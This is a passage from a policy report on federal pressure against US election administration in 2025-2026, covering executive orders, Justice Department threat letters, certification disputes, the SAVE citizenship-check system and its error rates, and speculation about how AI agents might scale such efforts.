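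An incumbent could also use hacking to find a flaw and cite it as a reason to reject a result. In 2025 political appointees at the Department of Homeland Security asked CISA to secretly obtain a voting machine, hack it and report the findings for the White House, according to two former officials quoted in *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency* (Mannix, 2026). Independent researchers regularly and legitimately look for flaws in voting machines, but the appointees also told CISA not to alert the manufacturer, contrary to its normal practice. One of the former officials feared that the White House wanted something to keep "in their back pocket" in case it disliked an election result.

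CISA's staff told the appointees that the request was impossible, partly because the administration had just laid off the specialists who could have done the technical work. The appointees eventually gave up. A capable AI agent might now do much of that work without those specialists.

Mojave Research, a federal contractor, found vulnerabilities in election systems but no evidence of altered votes. Its executives said the government abruptly ended their work after Kurt Olsen, a Trump adviser, disputed the findings (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Voting machine researchers say federal work abruptly ended*). If an incumbent claimed that hackers had changed a count, officials in nearly every state could test the claim by counting the paper ballots, as Georgia did, provided they still had the ballots and could show that nobody had tampered with them.

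## Federal pressure on state and local election officials

A president has no direct authority over the offices that run elections, but the federal government can sue them, investigate them, withhold their grants and change the rules for their mail. The Trump administration tried or threatened all of these between March 2025 and the November 2026 midterms. Courts stopped most of the measures that would have changed how officials ran the election, but let the Justice Department keep threatening to prosecute those officials.

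### The two executive orders

President Trump signed one order on elections on March 25, 2025 and another on March 31, 2026.

| Subject | 2025 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | The Election Assistance Commission must require a passport or similar proof on the national mail registration form. The Pentagon must do the same on the form for military and overseas voters. | Homeland Security must send each state a list of confirmed adult citizens at least 60 days before a federal election. People may check and correct their own records. |
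| Voter rolls | Homeland Security and the head of DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, must compare state rolls with immigration databases, using subpoenas if necessary. | States may suggest changes to the citizenship lists. |
| Mail ballots | The attorney general must act against states that count ballots arriving after Election Day. | The Postal Service must propose rules requiring barcoded envelopes and limiting ballot mail to listed voters. |
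| Equipment | The commission must discourage barcodes and QR codes that hold votes, favor paper records and re-certify voting systems. | No terms |
| Prosecution | Prosecutors must give priority to noncitizen voting, and to election crimes in states that refuse to share information. | Prosecutors must give priority to officials who issue ballots to ineligible people, and to anyone who prints or distributes such ballots. |
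| Federal money | Agencies must withhold or review grants to states that do not comply. | Agencies must withhold funds from noncompliant states and localities where the law allows it. |
| Other terms | Agencies must keep noncitizens out of election administration, enforce the ban on foreign donations and end work under a 2021 order on voting access. | States should keep records of who voted, though not the ballots, for five years. |

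The administration argued that states were ignoring federal law. The first order, the White House's *Preserving and Protecting the Integrity of American Elections* (2025), compares the United States unfavorably with Germany and Canada, where local officials count paper ballots in public. It likens counting late-arriving mail ballots to letting people vote in person three days after Election Day, and cites a 2024 appeals court ruling that ballots must arrive by Election Day. Some of its aims, such as ending the use of QR codes to store votes, have support among independent security experts.

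The president's instructions were a legal problem because the Constitution leaves election rules to the states and Congress, and Congress set up the Election Assistance Commission as a bipartisan body. Three federal courts blocked much of the order, including its demand for citizenship documents, according to the news site Zeale. The Supreme Court also rejected the argument that federal law stops states from accepting ballots postmarked on time, according to *Why the Trump Election Interference Strategy Failed* (2026) by Bob Bauer, who was White House counsel under Barack Obama.

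Trump has since fired one of the commissioners, Ben Hovland. A commission made up of the president's allies might adopt similar rules on its own, which would avoid the objection that a president had ordered them. It would still need three votes, and opponents could argue that the rules went beyond the commission's powers.

The second order, *Ensuring Citizenship Verification and Integrity in Federal Elections* (Federal Register, 2026), relies more on law enforcement. It cites the president's duty to enforce criminal law and the federal guarantee of a republican form of government in every state. The White House press secretary said the order would make it "easier for Americans to vote and harder for people to cheat". Election-law experts raised the same constitutional objection to this order, according to International IDEA's *Executive order on mail-in ballots and citizen verification raises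 concerns* (2026).

### Postal rules and grants

The 2026 order was an attempt to control who could vote by mail through the Postal Service's general power to make rules for the mail. Under the order, a state would tell the service 90 days before a federal election whether it planned to mail ballots, and could submit a list of voters 60 days before. The service would not carry ballots for anyone not on its own list for that state.

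For the 2028 election, the 60-day deadline would fall on September 8, much earlier than any state's deadline for requesting a mail ballot, as the Voting Rights Lab (2026) noted of the order. A voter who broke a leg in October and needed a mail ballot would depend on the state and the Postal Service to update the list in time. The Supreme Court kept the rule from applying in 2026, but Justice Kavanaugh's concern about lack of time would not help the states in 2028 if the Postal Service issued a rule early enough.

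The threats to withhold money were weaker. Under the 2025 order, states could lose election grants for refusing a registration form that demanded proof of citizenship, or for counting ballots that arrived late. Courts rejected the legal claims behind both conditions. The order also directed the Justice Department to review its law enforcement grants to states that would not cooperate. Losing those grants could put more pressure on a governor than losing election grants, because it would affect police budgets. Both orders limit such cuts to what the law allows, so a state could challenge each cut in court.

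### Letters threatening prosecution

In mid-October 2026, the Justice Department told officials in California and Washington State to set aside the ballots of people it suspected of being ineligible, or face possible prosecution. It named about 20,000 people in California and 400 in Washington, and later conceded that the California list had a high error rate. It also sent warnings to election officials across the country. *The Trump administration’s threats to prosecute election officials have stoked fear* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that federal agents visited some election offices to press officials to set ballots aside.

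The department relied on criminal laws against noncitizen voting, conspiracy and false statements. To convict an official, prosecutors would generally have to prove knowledge or intent, which would be difficult if the official had followed state law and accepted a registered voter's ballot. But an investigation alone can leave a county clerk with large legal bills and a lot of worry.

Courts refused to make California set the ballots aside. A federal judge wrote on October 28 that doing so would "wreak havoc" on an election already under way. The Supreme Court rejected the department's emergency request on November 2, with no noted dissents.

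Several civil rights groups and unions representing election workers sued separately over the threats. In late October, Federal District Judge Trina Thompson temporarily barred the department from threatening officials based only on unsubstantiated claims about voters. Her order still allowed investigations, according to *Justice Connection Amicus Briefs Sought to Protect Voters and Election Workers* (Justice Connection, 2026). Justice Connection, a group of former department employees, supported the plaintiffs.

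On November 2, three judges on the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended Thompson's order. Late that night, a majority of the court's active judges voted to throw out that decision, which restored her order hours before the polls opened, according to Raw Story's *9th Circuit hits Trump with late-night ruling barring threats against election officials* (2026). On Election Day, after voting had begun, a panel of 11 judges suspended the order again by 6 votes to 5.

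Judge Eric Miller, a Trump appointee, wrote for the majority that the department was merely "expressing its views about criminal statutes" (Knutson, 2026, *Trump administration can threaten election officials again after latest appeals court reversal*). Miller also agreed with the three judges that the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidation does not apply to the federal government, and that these plaintiffs could not sue under it. Chief Judge Mary Murguia, dissenting, argued that the ruling contradicted the court's decision a week earlier, which found that federal officials had no authority to press a state not to count the disputed ballots. She wrote that they could now get the same result by threatening to prosecute anyone who refused.

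Murguia's objection is persuasive because a frightened official might set ballots aside without any court order. Miller's side also has a reasonable argument, since judges rarely stop prosecutors from investigating or warning people about the law. Thompson's order was due to expire on November 16 anyway, and a ruling on a temporary order does not settle whether the letters were legal. The ruling is still useful to a future incumbent, particularly because the Ninth Circuit covers Arizona and Nevada, two closely contested states.

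Letters are also the form of pressure that AI could scale up most easily. A language model could write a different letter to every election office in the country, citing local procedures and naming local staff, and AI agents could send reminders. This is a prediction, and the 2026 campaign did not need such methods. Small offices without a lawyer could use the same models to check whether a threat had any legal basis, but a clerk might still not want to risk defying it.

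### Investigations and seized ballots

Federal agents can search an election office if a judge finds probable cause of a crime and issues a warrant. The administration has seized ballots and equipment in Fulton County, Georgia, in an investigation into the 2020 presidential election. The winner of that election had already served a full term, so the seizure could not change the result.

It would be much more serious for federal agents to take ballots during a count. Officials cannot audit ballots they do not have, and even if the agents returned every ballot, the losing side could argue that somebody had tampered with them. A county could ask a judge to order their return, but might lose several days. Seizing ballots also requires fewer people to cooperate than any other form of federal pressure. The administration never explicitly ruled out seizing ballots or machines in 2026, according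 to *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026).

### When a board refuses to certify

An incumbent can also try to persuade local officials to withhold a result. After the canvass, a county board votes on whether to certify the totals and send them to the state. A majority can vote no, or an evenly divided board can deadlock. State laws generally require boards to certify and leave suspicions of fraud to recounts, investigations and lawsuits. If a board refuses, the state's chief election official or a voter can ask a court to order it to certify.

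| Board | What it did | How the dispute ended | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayne County, Michigan, November 2020 | Split 2 to 2, with both Republicans voting no | Both changed their votes after a public outcry | A few hours |
| Otero County, New Mexico, June 2022 | Refused unanimously to certify a primary | The state supreme court ordered it to certify | 4 days |
| Cochise County, Arizona, November 2022 | Voted 2 to 1 to delay past the legal deadline | A judge ordered it to certify that day | 3 days |
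| Washoe County, Nevada, July 2024 | Voted 3 to 2 against certifying recounts of two local races | Reversed itself after the state went to court | 7 days |

Cochise County shows how a refusal can backfire. Leaving out the Republican county's roughly 47,000 votes could have given Democrats a closely fought congressional seat. Arizona prosecutors later charged the two Republican supervisors who had voted for the delay. One, Peggy Judd, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor in 2024 and received probation. The other, Tom Crosby, pleaded not guilty.

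State boards can cause the same problem. Michigan's board has two members from each party, and in November 2020 it certified Biden's victory only because one Republican, Aaron Van Langevelde, voted with the Democrats while the other abstained. His party did not nominate him for another term. Michigan voters have since amended the state constitution to make certification a purely clerical duty. In Georgia, a judge ruled in October 2024 that county officials must certify results even if they suspect fraud.

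States will have 36 days after the 2028 election to issue their certificates of ascertainment. Courts that moved as fast as they did in these past cases would have time to deal with a county that refused early on. But in all four cases, the state's chief election official was a Democrat who wanted the county to certify. A refusal that the governor and secretary of state supported would be harder to overcome, especially if it came just before the deadline.

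Federal lawyers could also try to delay certification, as the Justice Department did in its suit over Alaska's Senate race. A court dismissed that suit for lack of standing, but the dismissal did not rule out similar suits by federal lawyers.

### Republican resistance and staff turnover

Officials of both parties spent about a year preparing for federal interference. *How could Trump interfere in the midterms?* (Parks, 2025) reports that Minnesota's Democratic secretary of state, Steve Simon, compared the work to planning for natural disasters. When the Justice Department demanded West Virginia's voter roll, the state's Republican election chief objected that the department had no authority to run a state's elections. In *Sharing the Facts About Federal Interference in the 2026 Election* (2026), the States United Democracy Center, an advocacy group that opposes the administration's policies,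 cites the objection as evidence of resistance in both parties.

Bauer also thinks opposition from state and local Republicans limited what Trump could do. After the election, Thomas Galvin, a Republican on the board that runs elections in Maricopa County, Arizona, told fellow Republicans who spread fraud claims, "you need to stop". He blamed them for destroying the state's party.

State and local resistance to federal pressure depends on who holds the election posts. *Election interference didn't simply disappear on its own* (Klas, 2026) reports that voters in November elected 99 candidates who had denied the legitimacy of past elections, including the governors of Florida and Tennessee. Republicans with similar views lost the races for secretary of state in Arizona and Nevada.

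Experienced staff are also leaving. The Bipartisan Policy Center found that 39 percent of local election offices had changed their chief official in the four years to 2022, compared with 28 percent in the four years to 2004. The rise began well before 2020, so threats explain only part of it, but they may be making it worse. A third of local officials in a 2026 survey had personally faced threats, harassment or abuse over their work, and half feared for their colleagues' safety, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted in Political Wire's *The State Officials Defending the Midterms From Trump* (2026). Inexperienced clerks are more likely to make honest mistakes that later look like fraud, and may be less sure about refusing an improper federal demand.

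### The 2026 midterms

Election Day, November 3, was mostly routine. About 123 million people voted, an unusually high number for a midterm. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, the House by a very wide margin. Losing Republican candidates conceded, and by the end of the night no major statewide or national Republican had disputed the results, according to *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized* (Huseman, 2026).

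Trump told the *New York Times* that night that he would accept the results, but by Saturday he was reposting comments that questioned them. Still, he had not mounted anything like his effort to overturn the 2020 result. The following week, News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026) reported that Republicans were looking for explanations of their losses and that researchers were watching whether Trump would steer them toward fraud claims.

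### Why no confrontation came

In a Votebeat report published the day after the election, Jessica Huseman raised three possible explanations: the courts, officials' preparations and a defeat too large to challenge. She found that the decisive margins left little room for a dispute, but that election officials did not know whether their preparations had deterred anyone.

The wide margins are a good explanation for the quiet after the vote. Jonathan Diaz of the Campaign Legal Center, which had helped fight the administration in court, told Klas that an election is much harder to overturn after a wide loss. To keep the House, Republicans would have had to dispute dozens of seats in many states at once.

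Courts had decided before anyone knew the result that mail ballots would go out under the usual rules and that California did not have to set aside the disputed ballots, so the margins cannot explain either outcome. By mid-October, at least 34 federal district court decisions had gone against the administration, according to a Brennan Center count that Bauer quotes. Republican presidents had appointed 12 of the judges, and Trump had appointed eight of those 12. Bauer adds that the administration damaged its own cases by making claims that turned out to be unfounded. In Nevada, it alleged that thousands of noncitizens were on the rolls, but the state's review found none.

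Preparation is the hardest explanation to test. Democrats had rehearsed dozens of scenarios, including seized voting machines and a false claim of a foreign attack, according to News From The States' *Trump accepts the blue tsunami, despite months of election legal battles, threats* (2026). The lawyers and state attorneys general who won the court cases had also prepared for months, which helped the courts act in time. It is unknown whether this preparation also discouraged the White House from trying anything else.

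Another possibility is that the administration never meant to carry out its threats, but it seems to have meant at least some of them. It seized ballots in Fulton County and took its California case to the Supreme Court. Two days after the vote, the conservative outlet Townhall published *So What Happened to All the Talk of Election Interference?* (Curtis, 2026), which questioned the Democrats' warnings. Critics of the administration also suspected that some of the threats were for show. Hovland, the dismissed commissioner, thought they created "a lot of noise, a lot of confusion, a lot of doubt" that might keep people from voting.

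Courts therefore probably did the most to protect the running of the election, and the margins did the most to protect the result. Neither explains why the administration did not try to seize ballots in November. Bauer suggests that polling or legal advice may have deterred the White House, but says that only future access to its papers and witnesses might settle the question.

### A close presidential race

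The day before the midterms, Bloomberg called Trump's response to a close finish one of the election's biggest remaining unknowns, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump’s Voting Threats Loom* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *TPM’s Comprehensive Guide To How Senate Swing States Certify Their Elections* described a scenario in which control of the Senate depended on a few thousand votes in one state and the Justice Department joined the fight over certification. Neither situation arose.

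In a presidential election, an incumbent could easily concentrate federal pressure on a few close states. In 2020, those could have been Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin, the three closest states that Biden won. The incumbent would also have more at stake personally than in a midterm. A state that missed the deadline for its certificate could lose its electors, whereas a late result in a House race usually leaves a seat empty only temporarily.

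An outside analysis of the California list found that about 40 percent of the 20,000 people on it were not on the state's voter roll, leaving about 12,000 who were. If all 12,000 had voted and split 60 to 40 between two candidates, throwing out their ballots would have changed the margin by 2,400 votes. A change that size would not have reversed Biden's 11,779-vote win in Georgia in 2020. But 12,000 disputed ballots would have exceeded his lead, so an incumbent could have claimed that the result was in doubt and pressed officials not to certify it.

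States would have some advantages in 2028. Their lawyers have already litigated many of these cases, and Democrats have won control of Arizona's governorship and legislature. But courts would have to settle every serious dispute within the 36 days before certificates are due. In 2026, the Ninth Circuit reversed itself twice in one day on whether the Justice Department could threaten the people counting the votes.

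## Checking voter rolls against federal databases

The Justice Department's lists of suspected noncitizens in California and Washington State came out of a larger federal effort to compare voter rolls with government databases. The main tool is Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a Homeland Security system that state agencies use to check whether federal records list someone as a citizen. After an overhaul in 2025, SAVE confirmed tens of millions of voters as citizens. It also flagged some citizens as possible noncitizens, and some of them lost their registrations. An incumbent president cannot remove anyone from a state's voter roll, but federal agencies choose the data behind the flags, and state officials who trust the flags may remove the voters.

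### From benefit checks to whole voter rolls

Congress ordered a system for verifying immigration status in 1986, and agencies used it to check whether noncitizens qualified for public benefits. States have also used it to check voters since 2005, but it was badly suited to this because officials had to look up one person at a time and normally needed that person's immigration file number. Election offices often do not know that number, and most US-born citizens do not have one.

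Homeland Security launched a new version on May 22, 2025, two months after the president's first executive order on elections. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the ruling that later blocked this version, identifies three main changes. SAVE now searches Social Security records, covers citizens born in the United States and accepts a file listing many people at once. The government's own account, by Sauer (2026), in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, describes much the same process. (John Sauer, the solicitor general, represents the administration in the Supreme Court.) A check works like this:

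1. A state that has an agreement with Homeland Security fills in a spreadsheet with voters' names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. It can upload its entire voter roll.
2. SAVE sends the entries to the Social Security Administration, whose system reports whether the number, name and birth date match a record. It also returns a death indicator and a citizenship code, which is "A" for a citizen, another letter for various other statuses, or blank.
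3. If the record shows a living citizen, the check ends.
4. If the record suggests a noncitizen and either agency has an immigration file number, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. If those do not confirm citizenship, an analyst reviews the case and may look at paper files. Without a file number, SAVE stops and asks the state for more information.
5. Whenever the answer is anything other than "U.S. citizen", the standard agreement tells the state to ask the voter for proof of citizenship.
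6. In Texas, the voter has 30 days to send proof. County officials cancel the registration of a voter who does not.

These steps are ordinary record matching, followed in some cases by human review. Neither the court nor the government mentions machine learning when describing them.

### Why the checks flag citizens

The best-documented mistakes occur when a voter is matched to the right record but the record is out of date. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the Social Security Administration records their citizenship status at that time. They do not have to report a change until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit. A naturalized citizen's name, number and birth date can therefore all match while the citizenship code is out of date, so better name matching would not fix these mistakes.

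Other citizens are missing from the records that could confirm their citizenship. SAVE cannot confirm the status of some categories of foreign-born citizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). For example, children can become citizens automatically when a parent naturalizes, and some never apply for their own citizenship certificate. Older Social Security files may also have gaps, because the Social Security Administration has required proof of citizenship or immigration status only since October 1972.

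The search of 16 further systems could catch some of these errors, since Homeland Security keeps naturalization records. But the search runs only if someone supplies an immigration file number or the Social Security file contains one. Without that number, the federal government may ask the state to demand proof of citizenship from a voter when one of its own databases already contains that proof.

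According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Homeland Security warned in internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025 that inaccurate Social Security data could cause "incomplete or false results". The same reviews rated the new system "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on federal agencies' use of personal records. States continued to upload their voter rolls after these reviews.

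### What the checks found

By the summer of 2026, the new version had confirmed more than 65 million voters in 26 states as citizens and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to Sauer. That is about one in 2,300 voters. Texas ran all 18 million of its registered voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724, or about one in 6,600.

Texas then left counties to follow up. In Travis County, which includes Austin, a quarter of the flagged voters had already proved their citizenship. The share of citizens among them may have been higher, because others could have been citizens without proof on file. But Travis County's results may not be typical of other counties.

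Four naturalized citizens in Texas, all members of the League of Women Voters, described in sworn statements what happened after they were flagged. Two kept their registrations by sending in proof of citizenship. The other two had their registrations cancelled, one without knowing it, and were still off the rolls when they made their statements. The League of Women Voters (2026) blamed what it called a "haphazard and poorly vetted" overhaul.

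The number of cancellations does not show how many noncitizens were on the rolls. A county cancels the registration of anyone who does not send proof of citizenship, including citizens who moved, overlooked the letter or took it for a scam. Some people may also face criminal consequences. Texas announced in October 2025 that it would refer people it deemed noncitizens to the state attorney general if they had voted.

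### How a tiny error rate can spoil a list

Nearly everyone on a voter roll is a citizen, so even a very accurate check can produce a list with many wrong names. Suppose SAVE wrongly flags 0.02 percent of citizens, or one in 5,000. Checking 65 million voters would then produce about 13,000 wrong flags. The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many noncitizens are registered. The table assumes that SAVE flags 90 percent of them.

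| Noncitizens on the rolls (hypothetical) | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 13,000 | 74% |
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 13,000 | 42% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 13,000 | 13% |

The check is equally accurate in every row, and it correctly identifies 99.98 percent of citizens. But a flagged person is less likely to be a noncitizen when noncitizen registration is rarer.

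The government has not published SAVE's error rate, but even if all 28,635 flags were wrong, they would amount to about 0.044 percent of the voters checked. If a quarter were wrong, as in Travis County, the system would have wrongly flagged about 7,200 citizens, or 0.011 percent. An official could then truthfully call the system more than 99.9 percent accurate even though one flag in four was a mistake.

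These totals do not show how many citizens had to prove their status. Under the standard agreement, states are also supposed to contact voters when a search is inconclusive, and the 28,635 may not include all of those voters.

Homeland Security could measure the share of wrong flags fairly cheaply. If officials established the citizenship of everyone in a random sample of 400 flagged people, their estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. Publishing the estimate would help counties decide how much weight to give a flag.

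At this scale, wrong removals are unlikely to decide a presidential election by themselves. The flags average about 1,100 per state, and Biden's narrowest state win in 2020, in Arizona, was by 10,457 votes. A bigger risk, as with the California list, is that an incumbent cites the flags to dispute a close result.

### The case for checking and the objections

The government's strongest argument is that Congress told it to do this. A 1996 law requires Homeland Security to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship, and another federal law requires states to keep their rolls accurate. States do that through list maintenance, which means removing people who have died, have moved or are ineligible. Texas, Florida and three other states sued because the old version of SAVE could not handle most of their requests. Homeland Security later settled with four of them and promised to keep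 bulk uploads and searches by Social Security number.

Some ineligible people are registered to vote. In July 2026 the Justice Department cited a registration error in New Jersey that had improperly put 6,600 people on the rolls (Deese, 2026, *DOJ bolsters New Jersey suit after 6,600 illegal registrants discovered*). Sauer also argued that finding such cases strengthens public confidence in elections. After the June ruling, James Percival, Homeland Security's general counsel, accused the left of fighting to protect "problems they insist do not exist" (The Washington Times, 2026).

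The confidence argument would be more convincing if the administration gave equal attention to the voters SAVE did not flag. Even if every flag were correct, more than 99.9 percent of the voters checked would be citizens. That is reassuring, and it does not support claims that noncitizens vote in numbers that could swing national elections.

Sauer also argued that SAVE never definitively declares anyone a noncitizen and that states decide whom to remove. The first claim appears to conflict with the June ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, which lists "Lawful Permanent Resident", a noncitizen status, among the answers SAVE may return after an analyst's review. States do make the final decision, but under the federal agreement they are to ask for proof of citizenship after any answer other than "U.S. citizen", and some citizens will predictably fail to send it in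 time. Errors can also get through both federal and state checks if federal officials leave it to states to catch them and county officials assume that the federal data are sound.

Critics also object to combining so many personal records, a problem that better data would not fix. The Privacy Act grew partly out of opposition to a 1960s proposal for a federal data center that would combine different agencies' records on individuals. When Congress amended the act in 1988, it specified that the amendment did not authorize a "national data bank". The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argue that the new SAVE comes close to being one. Even an accurate database of nearly every adult could help a president single out opponents, and later administrations would inherit it.

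### The court cases

SAVE depends on states uploading their voter rolls, and many declined. The Justice Department demanded the records and sued states that refused. Courts repeatedly blocked these attempts, according to *Judge curbs Trump administration's noncitizen voting probes* (Lotz, 2026). Meanwhile, separate cases tested whether the government could use the data it already had.

| Date | Court | Decision |
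|---|---|---|
| November 17, 2025 | Federal trial court, Washington, D.C. | Declines to block the new SAVE, finding no irreparable harm yet |
| June 22, 2026 | Same court | Strikes down the new SAVE |
| July 7 | Federal trial court, Florida | Orders Homeland Security to restore access for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio under their settlement |
| September 4 | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Refuses, 2 to 1, to pause the June ruling |
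| September 25 | Supreme Court | Pauses the June ruling, with three justices dissenting |
| October | Federal trial court | Strikes down the Justice Department's policy of checking state rolls |
| October 21 | Federal trial court, California | Limits Homeland Security's voter investigations in nine states |
| November 2 | Federal trial court, Washington, D.C. | Stops the government from sharing its noncitizen lists |

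In June, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that the new SAVE broke several laws. The Social Security Act forbids officials to disclose Social Security numbers and related records obtained or maintained under laws passed since October 1990. The Privacy Act lets an agency share personal data only in limited circumstances, such as when the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Sooknanan held that checking voters was not compatible with issuing Social Security numbers. The agencies should also have announced the change at least 30 days in advance and invited comments, but their notices came more than five months after the launch.

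The government had not disputed Sooknanan's reading of the Social Security Act at that stage. When it did in July, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) objected to the new arguments and refused to pause the ruling. The appeals court majority agreed that the government had raised the point too late, and also thought the government's argument was wrong.

Judge Gregory Katsas, a Trump appointee, dissented. Law & Crime reports that he would have excused the late argument because so many eligibility decisions depend on SAVE. He also thought the government was probably right about the law. Social Security numbers date from 1936, so the agency holds its records under laws much older than 1990. Sauer added that the 1996 law lets agencies share citizenship information "notwithstanding" other laws, which would override both privacy statutes.

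The timing of the midterms influenced the Supreme Court's decision. The National Voter Registration Act (NVRA) of 1993 bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, but lets them make decisions about individual voters. The majority reasoned that Sooknanan's order prevented these individual checks and so hampered "efforts to assist state and local agencies". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, objected that the majority had ignored the harm to naturalized citizens who might lose their registrations or have to prove their status before voting.

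The Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) allows the new SAVE to operate until the appeal ends and the justices have dealt with any request to review the outcome. The decision did not settle whether the new system is legal.

Federal agencies had less success when they searched for noncitizens themselves. In October a judge struck down the Justice Department's plan to compare state voter rolls with immigration databases and press states to remove people. The plan would "run roughshod over longstanding laws", according to CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls* (2026). News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026) concluded that the effort to collect voter data had mostly failed.

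Homeland Security was also sending officers to question people. Its Unlawful Voter Initiative used a "target list" compiled from state voter rolls, commercial data and other sources. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín cited evidence of intimidation and barred field operations and interviews under the initiative that were likely to involve citizens in nine states. The department said it had no plans to question people it believed to be citizens. It also argued in court that it was reasonable to use the best available data, even if they were not perfect in all cases.

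On the eve of the election, Judge Tanya Chutkan stopped the government from sending its noncitizen lists to any more states or telling California and Washington to act on the ones they had. *In victory for voters, judge orders Trump administration to stop challenging votes* (Knutson, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had suggested it might have identified 17,000 people beyond those on the California list. Government lawyers admitted to Chutkan that the lists had wrongly flagged many citizens, according to *Judge blocks Trump administration scheme to disenfranchise voters* by the League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs.

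The administration's legal position is stronger when a state asks for help. The 1996 law requires Homeland Security to answer "an inquiry", and a state that uploads its own roll is making one. The law gives much less support to federal agencies that compile lists nobody requested and press officials to act on them. If courts keep to that distinction, an incumbent will have the most influence over voter rolls in states whose leaders want to cooperate.

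A Supreme Court case due for decision this term could matter more in 2028 than any of these rulings. Two appeals courts have held that the NVRA's 90-day ban on systematic removals covers removing noncitizens, and one has held that it doesn't. The administration argues that the ban does not protect people who were never eligible to vote. If the justices accept that argument, states could continue systematically removing flagged voters after August 9, 2028, when the ban would otherwise begin. A wrongly flagged citizen who received a letter in early October would have to find proof of citizenship before Election Day.

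Ten days after the midterms, Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* that election officials expected more federal pressure over noncitizens, although the recent rulings would make that pressure harder to apply.

### Lists of citizens

SAVE flags people for officials to look into. The March 2026 executive order goes further by calling for state-by-state lists of the people the government accepts as citizens, drawn from SAVE and other federal records. The deadline for sending out the lists before the midterms has passed, but federal officials indicated in September that work on them was continuing, according to NPR.

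The Supreme Court's August ruling in *Trump v. California* (2026) let key parts of the order go ahead, but a legal challenge to the citizenship lists was still under way in late September.

A federal list of citizens would make missing records more harmful. With SAVE, a voter missing from a database usually stays registered while the state follows up. If a state treated the federal list as complete, anyone missing from it would look ineligible. About 5 million people voted in Georgia in 2020. A list that left out 1 percent of them would omit about 50,000 eligible voters, more than four times Biden's margin there. They could ask for a correction only if they learned of the omission in time.

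### What AI agents would add

AI agents could combine more databases, investigate each flag, and choose whom to check, all of which now require staff. No public evidence shows that the government used agents for any of this in 2026, so any claim about their effects on voter rolls is a forecast.

Investigating flags is the most promising use of AI here. An agent could search naturalization files for people who have no immigration file number in their Social Security record, compare old addresses and spot likely changes of name. This could clear many citizens before a county sent them a letter. Human analysts already do similar work for SAVE, but only in some cases. But an agent could also make a weak case look strong by writing a detailed report based on a mistaken match, which a busy clerk might be reluctant to question.

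Adding databases, by contrast, would increase the number of citizens wrongly flagged. At the hypothetical 0.02 percent error rate, if the government used ten databases and each wrongly flagged a different 13,000 citizens, the total would be 130,000.

| Hypothetical system | Wrong flags before review | Wrong flags left if agents clear 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One database | 13,000 | 1,300 |
| Ten databases | 130,000 | 13,000 |

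With ten databases, even very good agents would leave as many wrong flags as one database produces without review. The real increase in wrong flags would probably be smaller, because databases that copy from each other tend to make mistakes about the same people. But an agency that spent its savings on wider searches could easily cancel out the benefit of better investigation.

Even if checking rolls and sending letters cost the government less, a person who receives a letter still has to find a passport or naturalization certificate and send a copy before the deadline. County staff still have to read the replies. If flags arrived faster than a county could process them, more citizens might miss an election while waiting.

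Choosing whom to check could tilt an election even if the software made mistakes at the same rate for both parties' voters. Suppose an incumbent's agency ran checks only in parts of one state that favored the opposition by 70 to 30, and officials wrongly removed 13,000 people there who would all have voted. The opposition would lose a net 5,200 votes, about half of Biden's 2020 margin in Arizona. Testing the software's accuracy would not reveal this bias, because it would come from the choice of neighborhoods. To detect it, outsiders would need to see who had been checked as well as who had been flagged.

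Homeland Security's list of nine states in October included Georgia, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all closely contested in recent presidential elections. It also included California and New York, where large immigrant populations could be a nonpartisan reason for a search, so the choice of states alone does not show a partisan motive.

The 2026 effort was limited partly by how many people it needed. According to a whistleblower disclosure that two Democratic senators released in September, officials moved fraud and national security staff onto the Unlawful Voter Initiative with minimal training. The staff allegedly worked under heavy pressure with "highly questionable data". With AI agents, an incumbent could run a similar operation without pulling investigators off other work, and fewer employees would be in a position to report it.

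Whether cheaper checking reduces errors therefore depends mostly on the rules for using it. It would probably help if agents had to check each flag against naturalization records, officials published the error rate, and no voter lost a registration just for failing to answer a letter. Without those rules, an administration under pressure to find noncitizens before an election would have a strong incentive to search more widely and send out the results quickly.

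## Automated mass challenges to voters' eligibility

Most states let one voter challenge another's eligibility, and since 2020 activists who believe fraud is widespread have used record-matching software to file challenges in bulk. People filed at least 185,232 challenges in 2024, according to a Brennan Center count reported in Ms. Magazine's *A Jim Crow-Era Voter Suppression Tool Is Back* (2026). Nearly half were filed in Georgia. Very few of the challenges removed anyone from the rolls, but answering them takes up election officials' time, and even a failed mass challenge leaves a list of supposedly suspicious voters that an incumbent could use to dispute a loss.

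### How a challenge works in Georgia

A Georgia voter can challenge either another person's registration or their right to vote in a particular election. Georgia's *O.C.G.A. § 21-2-229* (2026) requires a challenge to a registration to be in writing, give specific grounds and come from a voter in the same county or municipality. It expressly allows one voter to challenge an unlimited number of people. The registrars must notify each person and set a hearing within ten business days.

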